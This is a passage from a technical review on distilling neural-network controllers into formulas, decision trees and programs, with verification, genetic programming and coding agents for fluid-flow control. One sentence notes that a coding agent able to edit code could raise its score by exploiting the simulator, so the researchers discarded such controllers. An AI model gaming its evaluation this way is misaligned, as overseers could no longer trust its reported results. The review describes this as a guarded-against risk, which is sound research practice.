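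Something similar may have happened with the cylinder. Zolman and colleagues took most of their samples from inside the loop that the network traced in the learned model, but both controllers left that loop in the full simulation. The cubic controller entered regions where the 20 fitted polynomials disagreed, and it had trouble getting back.

Their way of measuring this disagreement could serve as a warning. If C is the covariance matrix of the coefficients across the 20 fits and Θ(x) is the row of library terms at x, the variance of the action is

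Θ(x) C Θ(x)ᵀ.

Suppose that only the coefficient of x³ is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 0.001. The action's standard deviation is then 0.125 at x = 5 and 1 at x = 10. An engineer could hand control to a backup whenever the action's standard deviation exceeds a limit. Agreement among the 20 equations is weaker evidence than disagreement, because they all share the same library. For example, cubics fitted to different samples of the scalar network between −5 and 5 would nearly all make the same error outside that range, turning the wrong way.

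### Searching for the formula itself

In *symbolic regression*, the computer chooses the form of the equation as well as its coefficients. It represents each formula as a tree, with operations such as + and tanh at the branching points and readings or numbers at the ends. An evolutionary search starts with many random trees, scores them, keeps the better ones, and makes new trees by changing a part of one or swapping parts between two. A simple score is

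error + λ × (number of nodes in the tree),

and the search tries to make this as small as possible. Many programs instead keep the most accurate formula of each length and leave the choice to the user.

For the scalar network, with states sampled evenly from −5 to 5, three candidates compare as follows.

| Formula | Nodes | Mean squared error | Distance from the target at which it loses control |
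|---|---|---|---|
| −0.427x | 3 | 0.169 | none, if its push is unlimited |
| −0.721x + 0.0196x³ | 8 | 0.032 | 5.16 |
| −1.5 tanh(0.8x) | 6 | 0 | 7.5 |

The tanh formula is both shorter and more accurate than the cubic, so the search would select it over the cubic for any per-node penalty λ. It would select the straight line only if λ were above 0.056. If the engineer leaves tanh out of the allowed operations, the search would select the cubic when λ is below about 0.027.

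The search needs good samples even when it has a good set of operations. Between −0.5 and 0.5, the line −1.2x has a mean squared error of only about 0.0001, so even a tiny penalty on length would favor it over tanh. Samples from that range alone would provide no evidence that the network levels off.

Symbolic regression is more flexible than fitting a fixed library, but much slower. Zolman and colleagues point out that there are vastly many possible formulas, and that evolutionary methods may have to evaluate many generations of them without derivatives to guide the search. They also note that earlier combinations of symbolic regression and neural networks mostly looked for a system's dynamics rather than a formula for its controller. The search can also work without a network to copy, if it scores each formula by running it on the plant.

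### Kolmogorov–Arnold networks

An engineer can also train a network in a form that is easier to turn into a formula. In a *Kolmogorov–Arnold network* (KAN), each connection applies its own trainable curve to a single number, and the nodes add up the results. Jagtap suggests using KANs as policies because a person can plot each curve, remove those that have little effect and replace simple ones with formulas.

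With two readings, a very small KAN computes

u = g(f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂)),

where f₁, f₂ and g are trained curves. Some useful rules fit this form exactly. The leaning switch from the turbulence experiments blows when 0.5u′ is at least as large as v′, so f₁ and f₂ are straight lines with slopes of 0.5 and −1, and g is a switch. Three plots would show the whole rule. Other rules need more layers. For example, a KAN can build the product x₁x₂ from

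[(x₁ + x₂)² − (x₁ − x₂)²]/4,

but a reader who saw only the separate curves might not recognise the product.

KANs are still more a proposal than an established method for control, at least in the high-speed flows that Jagtap considers, where their use as policies "has barely been explored". Researchers have compared them with ordinary networks on problems such as solving differential equations, but those comparisons give little evidence of how KANs behave in a closed loop. Jagtap lists as open questions how much training data they need, how they cope with noisy sensors, and whether their curves stay simple when the flow contains shocks.

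## How is a network turned into a decision tree or a program, and can the result be verified?

The streamwise switch that Sonoda and colleagues tested is a small decision tree. It compares one reading with one threshold, then blows or sucks. In a larger tree, each *internal node* compares a reading with a threshold and sends the state left or right, until it reaches a *leaf*, which holds an action. Trees and short programs can copy abrupt switching, which a cubic polynomial can't, and software can prove things about them that it can't prove about most networks. Much of the present work builds on two methods from 2018.

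### VIPER: a tree that is careful where it counts

The usual algorithm for growing a tree from data is CART. It starts with all the recorded states in one group, tries splitting them at every threshold on every reading, and keeps the split that leaves the two resulting groups purest. It then splits each of those groups in the same way. A common measure of impurity is 1 − Σpₖ², where pₖ is the share of the group's states in which the network took action k. This is 0 if the network always took the same action and 0.5 for an even mix of two.

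An engineer could run CART inside the DAgger loop, but the trees come out larger than necessary, because CART spends as many nodes on harmless mistakes as on fatal ones. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, fixed this with an algorithm named VIPER. Let Q(s, a) be the total reward to expect if the controller takes action a in state s and the network acts from then on, and let V(s) be the total if the network acts throughout. VIPER gives each state the weight

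w(s) = V(s) − (the lowest Q(s, a) for any action a),

which is the cost of the worst possible mistake there. Suppose that in the video game Pong the worst move costs 0.1 points when the ball is far away and a full point when it is about to pass the paddle. The second state then counts ten times as much as the first.

VIPER adds one step, resampling, to DAgger's loop. Before growing each new tree with CART, it draws a data set from all the records collected so far, picking each state with probability proportional to its weight. As in DAgger, the network labels the states that the latest tree visits, and the algorithm returns the tree that did best in validation.

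If training produced no estimate of Q, VIPER uses the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to each action.

Bastani and colleagues use a corridor to show why each disagreement with the network should be weighted by the reward it loses. A controller starts in the middle. A side door near the left end leads to a reward of, say, 30, and the right end has a reward of 29.5. The network walks left and takes the door. A rule that always goes left agrees with the network at every step but one, but it misses the door and earns nothing. A rule that always goes right disagrees almost everywhere and earns 29.5. Weighting the disagreements selects the second rule, even though a simple count would favor the first.

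DAgger's guarantee multiplies the error by the most reward that a single mistake can lose. VIPER's analysis instead weights each mistake in the error by the reward it loses, so a rule that errs only where mistakes lose little reward gets a much better guarantee. However, the proof assumes that fitting the rule is a convex problem, which growing a tree is not, so for trees VIPER is a heuristic with good results.

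| Score in Pong (maximum 21) | Nodes needed with VIPER | Nodes needed with equal weights |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 | 127 |
| 20 | 127 | 3,459 |
| 21 | 769 | 7,967 |

The last point takes six times as many nodes as the twenty before it. These trees also had an easier input than the network, because they received the positions and velocities of the ball and paddle, while the network plays from the screen image.

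*MAVIPER* (2022) extends VIPER to several agents that act together. VIPER has to query the network repeatedly. *So, Tell Me About Your Policy* (Dispoto, Bonetti and Restelli, 2025) avoids this by fitting a linear rule to a fixed set of recordings. Like VIPER, it puts extra emphasis on states where the choice of action matters. Its motivating example is share trading, where buying or not buying makes little difference on most days but a lot on a few.

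### Searching for a short program

In *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018) searched for controllers written in a small programming language. The engineer supplies a *sketch*, which fixes the program's general shape but not its details. For a simulated racing car, the sketch allowed any nesting of if-then-else statements, with a PID controller at the end of each branch. A PID controller, which is standard in industry, adds three terms based on the current error, the sum of recent errors and the latest change in the error.

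Their search algorithm, Neurally Directed Program Search (NDPS), first records a lap driven by a trained network. It generates a pool of programs that act much like the network on that lap, races them, and starts from the best. In each round it drives a lap with the current program, computes what the network would have done at each point, and adds those actions to the data. It then lists programs with a similar structure, shortest first, tunes their numbers by Bayesian optimisation, and moves to the one closest to the network. The search ends when the reward stops improving. The loop is essentially DAgger's, as *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (2025) also describes it, except that NDPS uses the reward to choose which program to keep.

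One of the resulting programs controls acceleration. If the car is within 0.001 of the centre line, the target engine speed g is 0.44 in the simulator's units, and otherwise it is 0.40. With r for the latest engine speed, the program computes

acceleration = 3.97(g − r) + 0.01 × (the sum of the last five values of g − r) + 48.79 × (the previous r − r).

This program uses two of the car's 29 sensors. An engineer can see at once that it holds the engine near a fixed speed, eases off slightly when the car drifts, and strongly counteracts sudden changes.

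Without the network's guidance, the search found a program that took 2:07 per lap on the easier of two tracks and none that could finish on the harder one. When Verma and colleagues left out either the sketch or the laps driven by the program itself, twelve hours of search found no program that could finish a race on either track.

The program was slower than the network. It took 61.6 seconds to lap the easier track, compared with 54.3 for the network, and was 45% slower on the harder one. But it finished on four tracks that neither controller had been trained on, while the network crashed on all of them. Slower driving may explain part of that advantage, since the comparison doesn't include a network trained to drive at the program's pace.

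*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) lists two versions of a 2019 successor, PROPEL. One searches for programs in a task-specific language, as NDPS does, and the other fits decision trees, as VIPER does.

### How large does the tree have to be?

In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokic (2026) distilled ten benchmark networks into trees with at most 1,024 leaves. The table shows six of the average scores.

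| Task | Network | Tree |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole (balance a pole on a cart) | 500 | 488 |
| MountainCar (rock a weak car up a hill) | −101 | −102 |
| Swimmer | 355 | 355 |
| LunarLander | 149 | 233 |
| HalfCheetah (a two-legged runner) | 8,898 | 5,023 |
| Walker2d (a two-legged walker) | 3,917 | 1,815 |

The trees match the networks on the simple tasks but lose about half the score on the two running and walking tasks. The tree scores higher than the network on LunarLander, which may mean that the network had overfitted.

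Ringer and Tokic suspect that the cap on leaves caused the loss, but they didn't try larger trees on the two hard tasks. By their account, they also fitted each tree to the network's own runs, so some of the loss may come from trees reaching states those runs didn't cover. Bastani and colleagues got much closer to their network's score on HalfCheetah, with 4,014 for the tree against 4,189 for the network, using a tree of 9,757 nodes, or 4,879 leaves. However, their network scored less than half as high as Ringer and Tokic's and may have been easier to copy.

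Tasks with many readings and smooth actions are hard for trees because the number of leaves needed grows quickly with the number of readings. Suppose a tree with one fixed action per leaf has to copy u = −1.2x to within 0.06 for x between −1 and 1. Each leaf can be at most 0.1 wide, so the tree needs 20 leaves. For u = −1.2(x₁ + x₂), with both readings in the same range, a leaf's widths in the two directions can add up to at most 0.1, so the tree needs at least 1,600 leaves. With three readings it needs at least 216,000, while a linear rule needs only three coefficients. Trees still work in practice because a controlled plant visits only a small part of this space and many errors are harmless.

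By contrast, a switch needs only two leaves if its boundary runs along an axis. The switch from the turbulence experiments compares 0.5u′ with v′, so its boundary is slanted, and a tree that tests one variable at a time would need many small splits to approximate it. A tree whose nodes can test weighted sums could represent it with one split.

Many leaves are unnecessary. Ringer and Tokic pruned their trees by removing the nodes that the controller visited least, running the smaller tree, and undoing any cut that lowered the score too much. They needed that check because some rarely visited nodes are crucial. Pruning shrank the CartPole tree to six leaves with no loss of performance. On a version of LunarLander with continuous thrust, a tree with 1,024 leaves scored 237 and one with 32 leaves scored 206. Scores did not fall steadily between those sizes, and a tree with 126 leaves scored only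 164. But individual scores varied by about 100 or more either way, so I would not read much into the order.

### Readable or checkable?

In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) used decision trees to copy networks that steer a team of drones over a 20-by-20 grid to capture three targets. At a depth of 15, each drone's tree has about 1,800 internal nodes and matches the network's action 97.9% of the time.

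An engineer who wants to know why a drone turned left at some moment can follow one path through this tree, with at most 15 comparisons, which is an advantage over the network. But the whole tree has some 1,800 rules for a single drone, and nobody could read them all and predict how the drone will behave in general. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) makes this objection to VIPER's trees, noting that the rules behind an action can always be computed, but that a person can't compute them unaided in a deep tree.

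What a tree's nodes compare affects how closely it matches the network and how easy it is to read, as does the number of nodes. Trees that used the drones' 14 raw readings agreed with the network only 78.2% of the time. Farooq and Iqbal raised this to 97.9% with 50 hand-designed features, such as the distance to the nearest target. A person can understand a split on that distance. The drones also send each other one of 128 message codes. These codes got their meanings during training, so a split on one explains little until somebody works out what it stands for. Ringer and Tokic likewise warn that the number of leaves is only a stand-in for readability, which would have to be tested in studies with people.

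A decision tree far too large for a person to read can still be easy for software to check. For the 769-node Pong tree, Bastani and colleagues computed how far the readings could move before the action changed, which is the distance from the current state to the nearest leaf with a different action. This took under 3 seconds per state. Reluplex, a verification tool for networks, took between 12 and 649 seconds on four states for a comparable network and hadn't finished the fifth after an hour. The 7,967-node tree took 36 to 40 seconds, so larger trees also take longer to check.

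### Checking a tree leaf by leaf

Each leaf of the tree covers a region of states that all get the same known action. If the engineer knows the plant's dynamics, a solver can compute where every state in that region goes next.

Take the scalar plant from the first section, x(t+1) = 1.2x + u, and a tree with three leaves:

- if x is above 0.5, u = −0.6
- if x is between −0.5 and 0.5, u = 0
- if x is below −0.5, u = 0.6

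We can prove, one leaf at a time, that a state within 0.6 of the target always stays within 0.6. The middle leaf moves any x between −0.5 and 0.5 to a value between −0.6 and 0.6. The right-hand leaf moves any x between 0.5 and 0.6 to a value between 0 and 0.12, and the left-hand leaf is its mirror image. Since no state can leave this range in one step, none can ever leave it. Engineers call such a range an *invariant set*. This short calculation covers infinitely many starting points and unlimited time, which no number of test runs could do.

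Often nobody knows a suitable invariant set, so the solver has to follow the states step by step. Suppose x starts anywhere between 0.4 and 0.7. The threshold cuts this interval in two. The part up to 0.5 moves to between 0.48 and 0.6, and the rest moves to between 0 and 0.24. The solver then cuts and moves these intervals in the same way, and checks whether each one overlaps the unsafe region. The number of intervals can grow quickly.

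With several readings, the pieces are boxes, which record the range of each reading but not how the readings are related. If two readings are always equal and both lie between 0 and 1, their difference is always 0, but a calculation that uses only the two ranges gives anything from −1 to 1. The computed boxes are therefore too large. The controller is safe if none of them touches the unsafe region, but it may also be safe if one does.

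An engineer can also write the tree, the plant and a failure as one set of inequalities and have a solver look for a state that satisfies them all. If no such state exists, the controller can't fail in that way; otherwise, the solver returns a concrete example of the failure.

### What the proofs cover

| Plant and controller | Result | Model of the plant |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified Pong, 31-node tree | never misses the ball, after a repair | exact equations; no friction, ball never too slow |
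| Cart and pole, 3-node tree | pole stays up for 10 steps | linear approximation |
| Cart and pole, VESPA | safe for at least 93 steps on average | known equations, enclosed in boxes |
| Mountain car, VESPA | reaches the goal within 200 steps in 53 of 60 cases | known equations, enclosed in slanted boxes |
| Five drones, about 1,800 nodes each | meets 16 of 18 requirements | grid, with a statistical model of the other drones |

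In the simplified Pong, a wall replaces the opponent. The tree played perfectly in 50 test games, but the solver found a case where it can lose. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle swings back and forth and may miss. Bastani and colleagues found two repairs. One adds a node at the top of the tree for this case, and the other lengthens the paddle from 8 units to 9, which changes the game rather than the controller. With either repair, the solver proved in under 5 seconds that the tree never loses. The original network did not fail on this example, so distillation can introduce a fault, though nobody knows whether the network has faults of its own. Bastani and colleagues couldn't attempt such a proof for the real Atari game because they had no equations for its motion.

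Ten steps is a very short time for a cart and pole. In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) distilled 21 VIPER trees for this task and checked them over 200 steps, and none passed. For 20 of the trees, they found actual starting points from which the controller fails. One tree with a nearly perfect average score failed from only 12 of 100 million sampled starts, so a test of 1,000 runs would have had about a 1 in 8,000 chance of finding a failure.

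VESPA also uses such failures to improve a tree. It traces each failure back to states from which the tree might still have recovered, starts half of the next training runs there, and checks the tree again. König and colleagues applied this to trees trained directly by reinforcement learning rather than copied from a network. On the cart and pole, the average number of provably safe steps rose from 64 to at least 93. No tree was proved safe for all 200 steps, mostly because the computer ran out of memory, and the average score fell from 496 to 423. On the mountain car, where "safe" means reaching the hilltop in time, none of the 12 original trees passed from every start. After retraining, 53 of 60 runs ended with a full proof. When the same loop was run without the traced-back failures, 46 did, so much of the gain came from repeated training and checking.

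The guarantee in the drone study is weaker. Farooq and Iqbal translated the trees into a model for PRISM, a program that computes the probabilities of events. The computed chance of a collision in a 200-step episode was 0.3%, below the limit of 1%. The drones missed two requirements. One was to capture all three targets at least half the time, and they did so 43.8% of the time. To keep the calculation manageable, Farooq and Iqbal examined the drones two at a time and described the others by statistics from 1,000 simulated episodes. They also let each drone occasionally take a random action instead of the one chosen by its tree. They state that they don't claim provably conservative bounds.

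Carrying the result over to the networks is harder still. In the worst case, each disagreement between tree and network causes a collision, so the network's risk is at most

0.003 + 200 × 0.021 ≈ 4.2,

which is useless as a limit on a probability. Farooq and Iqbal therefore simulated the networks for 10,000 episodes and found collisions in 0.2% of them. This is good evidence that the networks are safe in that simulated grid, but it comes from testing. The disagreements were mostly harmless, and only 7% of them occurred when another drone was close.

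Some properties can be verified without a model of the plant because they concern only the controller. Verma and colleagues proved that if the last few changes in engine speed add up to less than 0.006, their program's acceleration command changes by less than 0.49 from one step to the next. You can roughly check this bound by hand. The last term of the formula can change by at most 48.79 × 0.006 = 0.29, the first by about 0.02, and a switch between the two targets adds 0.16, for a total of about 0.48. The proof guarantees smooth commands, but doesn't show that the car stays on the track.

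### A state that never settles

The three-leaf tree keeps x within 0.6 of the target but doesn't bring x to it. If x starts at 0.1, the middle leaf does nothing, and x grows by a fifth at each step until it reaches 0.516 after nine steps. The tree then pushes x back to 0.019, and x starts growing again.

Adding leaves can't eliminate the wobble as long as each leaf holds a fixed action. In the leaf that contains the target, x(t+1) = 1.2x + c, where c is that leaf's action. If c is 0, any small error grows, and otherwise the tree pushes x away even when it is exactly on target. Extra leaves only make the wobble smaller. For example, two more leaves that push back by 0.12 when x is between 0.05 and 0.5 from the target keep it within 0.06. The weak outer push also limits the tree's range, since it can hold x only up to 0.6/0.2 = 3, while the network can hold it up to 7.5.

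A linear rule in the middle leaf solves the problem. With u = −1.2x between −0.5 and 0.5 and the same fixed pushes outside, the tree brings every starting x between −3 and 3 exactly to the target. Bastani and colleagues took a similar approach to the cart and pole. Neither their network nor the tree distilled from it was stable, because the reward required only that the pole not fall. They replaced the network with a teacher computed from the plant's equations and distilled it into a tree with one split and a linear rule in each leaf. Using a Lyapunov function and a polynomial approximation of the equations, they then proved that the system returns to its target when all four readings start within 0.03 of it. Such a proof must show that the state stays in the central leaf on its way to the target, because a different rule applies outside it.

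Gevaert, Peck and Saeys (2022), in *Distilling Deep RL Models Into Interpretable Neuro-Fuzzy Systems*, distilled networks into *fuzzy rules*, which have no hard boundaries. Each rule applies to a degree between 0 and 1, and the controller averages the rules' outputs, weighted by how strongly each rule applies. The distilled controllers nearly matched the networks on CartPole, MountainCar and LunarLander with two to six rules, but the same small controllers failed when trained directly.

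The scalar network needs just two fuzzy rules:

- if x is near 1, push by −1.5
- if x is near −1, push by 1.5

If the two rules apply to the degrees exp[−(x − 1)²/2.5] and exp[−(x + 1)²/2.5], the weighted average of their actions is exactly −1.5 tanh(0.8x), which is the network itself. No finite number of constant leaves can reproduce the network exactly. But the two rules are harder to check than constant leaves, because no region has a single fixed action. They are also harder to interpret than they look. At x = 1 the controller pushes by −0.996, not the −1.5 written in the rule, because the other rule still applies a little.

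## Is it better to search for the rule directly?

An engineer can search for a short rule without first training a network, by trying many readable rules on the plant and keeping the ones that work. These rules are judged only on closed-loop performance, and they can't inherit a network's mistakes. But they can be hard to find. When Verma and colleagues removed the network's guidance from their program search, the search found no program that could finish the harder of their two racetracks.

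### Breeding formulas on the flow itself

Genetic programming uses the same evolutionary search as symbolic regression, but scores each formula by running it on the plant. *Towards human-interpretable, automated learning of feedback control for the mixing layer* (Li, Cornejo Maceda and colleagues, 2020) applied it to a simulated mixing layer, where a fast stream slides past a slow one and their boundary rolls up into vortices. The controller could push the fluid up or down near the start of the layer, and 25 sensors farther downstream measured the fluid's velocity. The search built formulas from these readings and some ready-made periodic signals, using arithmetic and functions such as cos, tanh and exp. It tested 100 formulas in each of six generations.

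Nearly all of the first generation did worse than no control. The best formula at the end reduced the fluctuation energy at the sensors by 26%:

b = 0.075 − s₇ cos(s₂₂),

where b is the force, limited to between −1 and 1, and s₇ and s₂₂ are the velocity fluctuations at two sensors on opposite sides of the layer. The cosine makes only a small difference, so the rule mostly pushes against a single reading. The formula still doesn't tell a reader why it works. From the simulated flow, Li and colleagues found that the rule doesn't delay the vortices, as one might expect. It triggers smaller and more frequent ones early, and these neither grow nor merge.

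They also searched for a rule that makes the fluctuations stronger, and the best one raised their energy by a factor of 2.5:

b = −exp(s₄)/s₂₁.

The exponential is always positive and the force is nearly always at one of its limits, so in practice this rule switches the force between those limits according to the sign of s₂₁.

*Closed-loop control of an experimental mixing layer using machine learning control* (2014) describes an earlier test on a real flow. Periodic forcing tuned for one Reynolds number was less effective at another, while the best sensor-based control laws found by genetic programming adapted to the change.

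### Letting a coding agent write the controller

Genetic programming changes formulas at random. A *coding agent*, a language model that can write, run and revise programs, can instead read the results of a failed run and propose a specific correction. Weng's *Learning Beyond Gradients* (2026) argues that many hand-written rules were useful but took too much work to maintain, and that coding agents reduce this work.

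Garnier, Viquerat and Hachem (2026), in *Heuristic Learning for Active Flow Control Using Coding Agents*, tried this on 13 simulated tasks. Seven came from BEACON, a set of small benchmarks, and six from FluidGym, a set of larger ones that Becktepe, Franz and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Plug-and-Play Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Large-Scale Flow Control*. For each task, a coding agent inspected the available readings and actions, wrote a controller, ran it, and revised it using a log of every earlier attempt. Finally, it removed parts that made no difference and tested the resulting controllers on new starting conditions or longer runs.

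The agent had the same number of simulation steps as reinforcement learning, and steps from abandoned runs counted toward that limit. It could not train or load a network, change the reward, read hidden variables or copy the simulator to look ahead. Garnier and colleagues discarded controllers that broke these rules, because an agent that can edit code could otherwise raise its score by exploiting the simulator.

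The best rule scored higher than the best trained network on eight tasks, the same on two and lower on three. In a turbulent channel, the rule reduced drag by nearly 40%, compared with about 30% for the network.

### A rule for a falling film

One task is to flatten the waves on a liquid film with five jets, much as Belus and colleagues did with networks. Each jet has readings of the flow rate q over a stretch of film just upstream, where undisturbed film has q = 1. The rule works as follows:

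1. Describe the wave by four numbers: the average m of q − 1, the rise r from the first reading to the last, the bulge c of the middle reading above the average of the two ends, and the last reading's excess l over 1.
2. Combine them into one number, σ = m − 0.585r + 0.922c − 0.228l.
3. Wait 11 control steps, so that the wave has time to travel towards the jet.
4. Multiply by −0.348, reduce the result by 5% for each successive jet downstream, and add 0.026.
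5. Replace commands smaller than 0.05 with zero, and cut off the rest at −1 and 1.
6. Set the jet to 16% of this command plus 84% of its previous action.

Suppose the first jet's readings are 1, 1.2, 1.4, 1.2 and 1, a symmetric crest. Then m is 0.16, c is 0.4, and r and l are 0, so σ is 0.53. Eleven steps later the command is −0.348 × 0.53 + 0.026 = −0.16. Because of the smoothing, the jet moves only 16% of the way to this value in the first step and takes four steps to get halfway.

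The smoothing therefore adds its own delay. For a slowly changing signal, this delay is 0.84/0.16, or about 5 steps, which brings the total to about 16. An engineer who took the 11 steps as the wave's travel time would leave out about a third of the delay.

The weights alone don't show that the wave's local shape is more informative than the flow rate itself, as Garnier and colleagues conclude from the weight on c. The average m has a weight of 1, slightly more than c's, and which term contributes more depends on the wave. In the example c contributes more, but it would be zero if all five readings were 1.2. Removing one term at a time and retuning the others would be a better test.

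### A rule for a turbulent channel

For the channel, the rule uses a streamwise velocity u and a wall-normal velocity v at each wall point. It subtracts the average over the wall from each and divides by the standard deviation. With û and v̂ for the results, it computes

0.211û − 0.264v̂,

averages this with neighbouring points, removes any net flow through the wall and cuts off the result at −0.30 and 0.30. The wall blows most strongly under fast, descending fluid, the same pattern that Sonoda's and Guastoni's networks learned. The cut-off also matters, as it did for those networks. If û and v̂ were uncorrelated, the typical size of the sum before averaging would be 0.34, already above the limit.

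The rule is only partly local, because the control at every point depends on averages over the whole wall. These averages let the rule rescale its readings as control weakens the turbulence. Park and Choi needed a separate correction for this.

Removing this scaling cut the score to between 0.02 and 0.05, where 0.4 would mean a 40% drag reduction. Removing the streamwise term left a score of 0.10 to 0.16. Garnier and colleagues take the first result as evidence that relative rather than absolute fluctuations matter. But the weights 0.211 and 0.264 were tuned for scaled readings, so the score may have dropped because unscaled readings made the blowing too strong or too weak. A fair test would require retuning the weights after removing the scaling.

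### Similar actions, different stability

In a third task, the controller uses a pair of jets to reduce the drag on a cylinder. Garnier and colleagues compared their rule with networks trained by two standard algorithms, PPO and SAC, on the same 400 states. Actions can range from −1 to 1.

| Pair | Average difference in action | Share of states where they differ by less than 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Rule and PPO network | 0.285 | 22% |
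| Rule and SAC network | 0.341 | 14.5% |
| PPO and SAC networks | 0.173 | not reported |

Garnier and colleagues suggest that the rule and the PPO network learned compatible strategies in the states that occur under successful control. The evidence for this is weak, because the average difference between the two controllers' actions is larger than most of the rule's actions, which rarely exceed about 0.2 unless its signal changes quickly.

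The differences in action also don't predict which controllers remain stable. The cylinder task normally lasts 80 steps. When Garnier and colleagues extended the runs to 400, the rule and the SAC network stayed stable, but the PPO network, whose actions were closest to the rule's, lost stability soon after the point where its training runs had ended.

### What happens when the task changes

Garnier and colleagues moved three rules to different conditions, then let the agent adapt them.

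| Change | Score with the old rule | Score after adapting | What changed in the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cylinder, Reynolds number from 100 to 250 | −0.618 | 0.243 | the main signal, the constants and an added integral term |
| Convection, Rayleigh number from 80,000 to 400,000 | 0.497 | 0.694 | some smoothing added |
| Falling film, from five jets to ten | not reported | above the best network | four constants |

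The cylinder's score is its drag reduction minus a penalty for sideways force, so even the uncontrolled flow scores below zero. The convection task is to reduce the heat that fluid carries between a hot plate and a cold one. A higher Rayleigh number means more vigorous convection. The rule for this task cools each heater under fluid that is warmer than average and warms the others. The rule still worked in the stronger convection, and the adapted version has the same formula and gain.

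Adapting the film rule to ten jets took about 500 runs. It shortened the delay from 11 steps to 8, lowered the gain from 0.348 to 0.28 and raised the smoothing weight from 0.84 to 0.90. The heavier smoothing adds about 9 steps of delay instead of 5, so the total delay barely changed, from about 16 steps to 17. The fourth constant now makes each jet act 3% more strongly than the one before it, instead of 5% more weakly.

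A readable rule lets an engineer see which constants changed, but it doesn't make the constants right for the new conditions. On the cylinder, the old rule did badly until the agent revised it.

### How much the comparison proves

The ten wins and ties out of 13 come from comparing the best rule from any agent with the best network from any of three training algorithms. On the seven smaller tasks, four agents each had the full simulation budget. Their average normalised scores ranged from 0.50 for Google's Gemini to 1.13 for OpenAI's Codex, so an engineer who chose the wrong agent would have got a much worse rule. Codex cost about $12 per task in model fees. Garnier and colleagues thank OpenAI for support during the experiments.

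The networks may also have been easy to beat. Viquerat and Hachem helped create BEACON and its reference results. For FluidGym, Becktepe and colleagues used default training settings, which they say "may not reflect each algorithm's optimal performance". In the channel, the rule reached 40%, more than the reference network but less than Guastoni's, which reached 43% in a similarly small channel. Guastoni's network fell to 30% in a larger channel, and Garnier and colleagues tested their rule only in the small one.

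The rules and the networks can also have different information, even with equal simulation budgets. The film rule depends on stored readings, while a standard PPO or SAC network receives only what the task supplies at each step, so part of the rule's advantage may come from memory. For the harder cylinder flow, the rule uses the sideways force from the simulator's diagnostics when available, which networks don't normally receive. Giving the networks the same memory and signals would show how much of the advantage comes from the readable form.

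Some of the 13 controllers are not short feedback rules. The one for mixing a dye alternates between two wall motions every 4 steps, and the one for a vibrating cylinder follows a fixed schedule of 18 values. Neither uses a sensor, so neither can respond to a disturbance. The first cylinder rule does use feedback, but it starts with a weighted sum of the whole observation in a task with 302 sensors. Its last line is short, but a reader can't understand the controller from that line alone.

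The agents also had trouble using extra information. Garnier and colleagues gave them summaries of the entire flow around the cylinder, such as its pressure and vorticity. The best rule then scored −0.333, compared with −0.124 for the original rule and about 0 for the SAC network. Extra information can't make the best possible rule worse if the original readings are still available, so the search must have missed better rules. Removing sensors did less harm. In a convection task, cutting the readings from 192 to 48 hardly affected the rules' performance, while networks trained with a third algorithm, TD3, got steadily worse. With 12 readings, both performed badly.

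### A swimmer with a 244-line controller

In *Self-Evolving Scientific Agent Designs Physically Reasoned White-Box Fluid Control*, Sun, Guo and colleagues (2026) used agents on a harder problem. A simulated fish-like swimmer with two joints has to reach a target through the turbulent wake of four cylinders, and the controller can set only the joints' angular accelerations. The search started from a program that made the swimmer move without using the target's location. In each of 20 rounds, four agents each revised a controller, so one search needed 81 simulations, including one of the starting program. The agents also rewrote the advice they passed to later rounds and could consult notes on fish swimming and robot control.

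Sun and colleagues ran the search five times and tested the resulting controllers, unchanged, in 12 new settings with a different target, flow speed or arrangement of cylinders. The five controllers reached the target in 52 of 60 tests, and the best one succeeded in all 12 of its tests. Five PPO networks that had reached the original target failed in all 60 of theirs.

The difference is large, but the networks had trained with only one target and one arrangement of cylinders. The agents had developed their controllers in the same single setting, but their instructions ruled out memorised routes, fixed cylinder positions and the use of elapsed time. A network trained on varied targets would perform much better. So the experiment is better evidence that these restrictions help than that readable code helps in general.

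The best controller is 244 lines long, over seven times as long as the starting program, but its main idea is simple. The swimmer keeps a wave travelling down its body and turns by bending harder during the half of each stroke that already moves it the right way. Sun and colleagues removed parts of the controller and repeated the run from three starting moments. The swimmer never arrived without steering towards the target, and without the stronger half-stroke it arrived about 13 time units late on a trip that normally takes about 34. Removing any one of the parts added last made almost no difference. Sun and colleagues suggest that these parts may work together or help in other flows. Removing them all at once and repeating the 12 tests would show whether the controller could be much shorter.

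In three dimensions, searches that started from a finished two-dimensional controller gave better and more consistent results than searches that started from the basic swimmer. There were only three searches of each kind, and all the tests were simulations.

### What a trained network still offers

If the engineer only wants a rule, searching for it directly clearly takes less computation. In Garnier's comparison, training the network used as much simulation as the whole search for a rule, and distillation would add to that. But an engineer who needs to know what an existing network will do still has to distill it, because a rule found separately may control the plant well without showing how the network behaves.

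A network also gives the engineer a score to aim for. On the three tasks where a network beat the rule, its score shows that better performance is possible. Without that score, the engineer might have stopped searching too soon.

Networks can also find strategies that people then simplify. Sonoda and colleagues thought of their streamwise switch after looking at maps of trained networks. The language models behind the coding agents may have learned about published flow-control studies, including this one, in training. The agents' channel rule is therefore weak evidence that direct search would have found the streamwise pattern without any networks.

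A network can also transfer at least as well as a rule. Lagemann, Mokbel and colleagues (2025), in *The HydroGym Reinforcement Learning Platform for Fluid Dynamics*, trained a network only in a simplified channel and then used it on a simulated wing section, where it reduced friction drag by 38% without retraining. Garnier's cylinder rule needed revision after a much smaller change.

The two approaches could also work together. A trained network can label any recorded state with very little computation, so a coding agent could discard rules that disagree with the network in important states before simulating them. Guidance from a network helped Verma's program search a great deal, but it would also favour rules that resemble the network and might discard a better one that works differently. Garnier and colleagues barred their agents from loading trained networks, so their results don't show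 whether this help would justify training one.

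## When does a rule stop working because its inputs or effects have changed?

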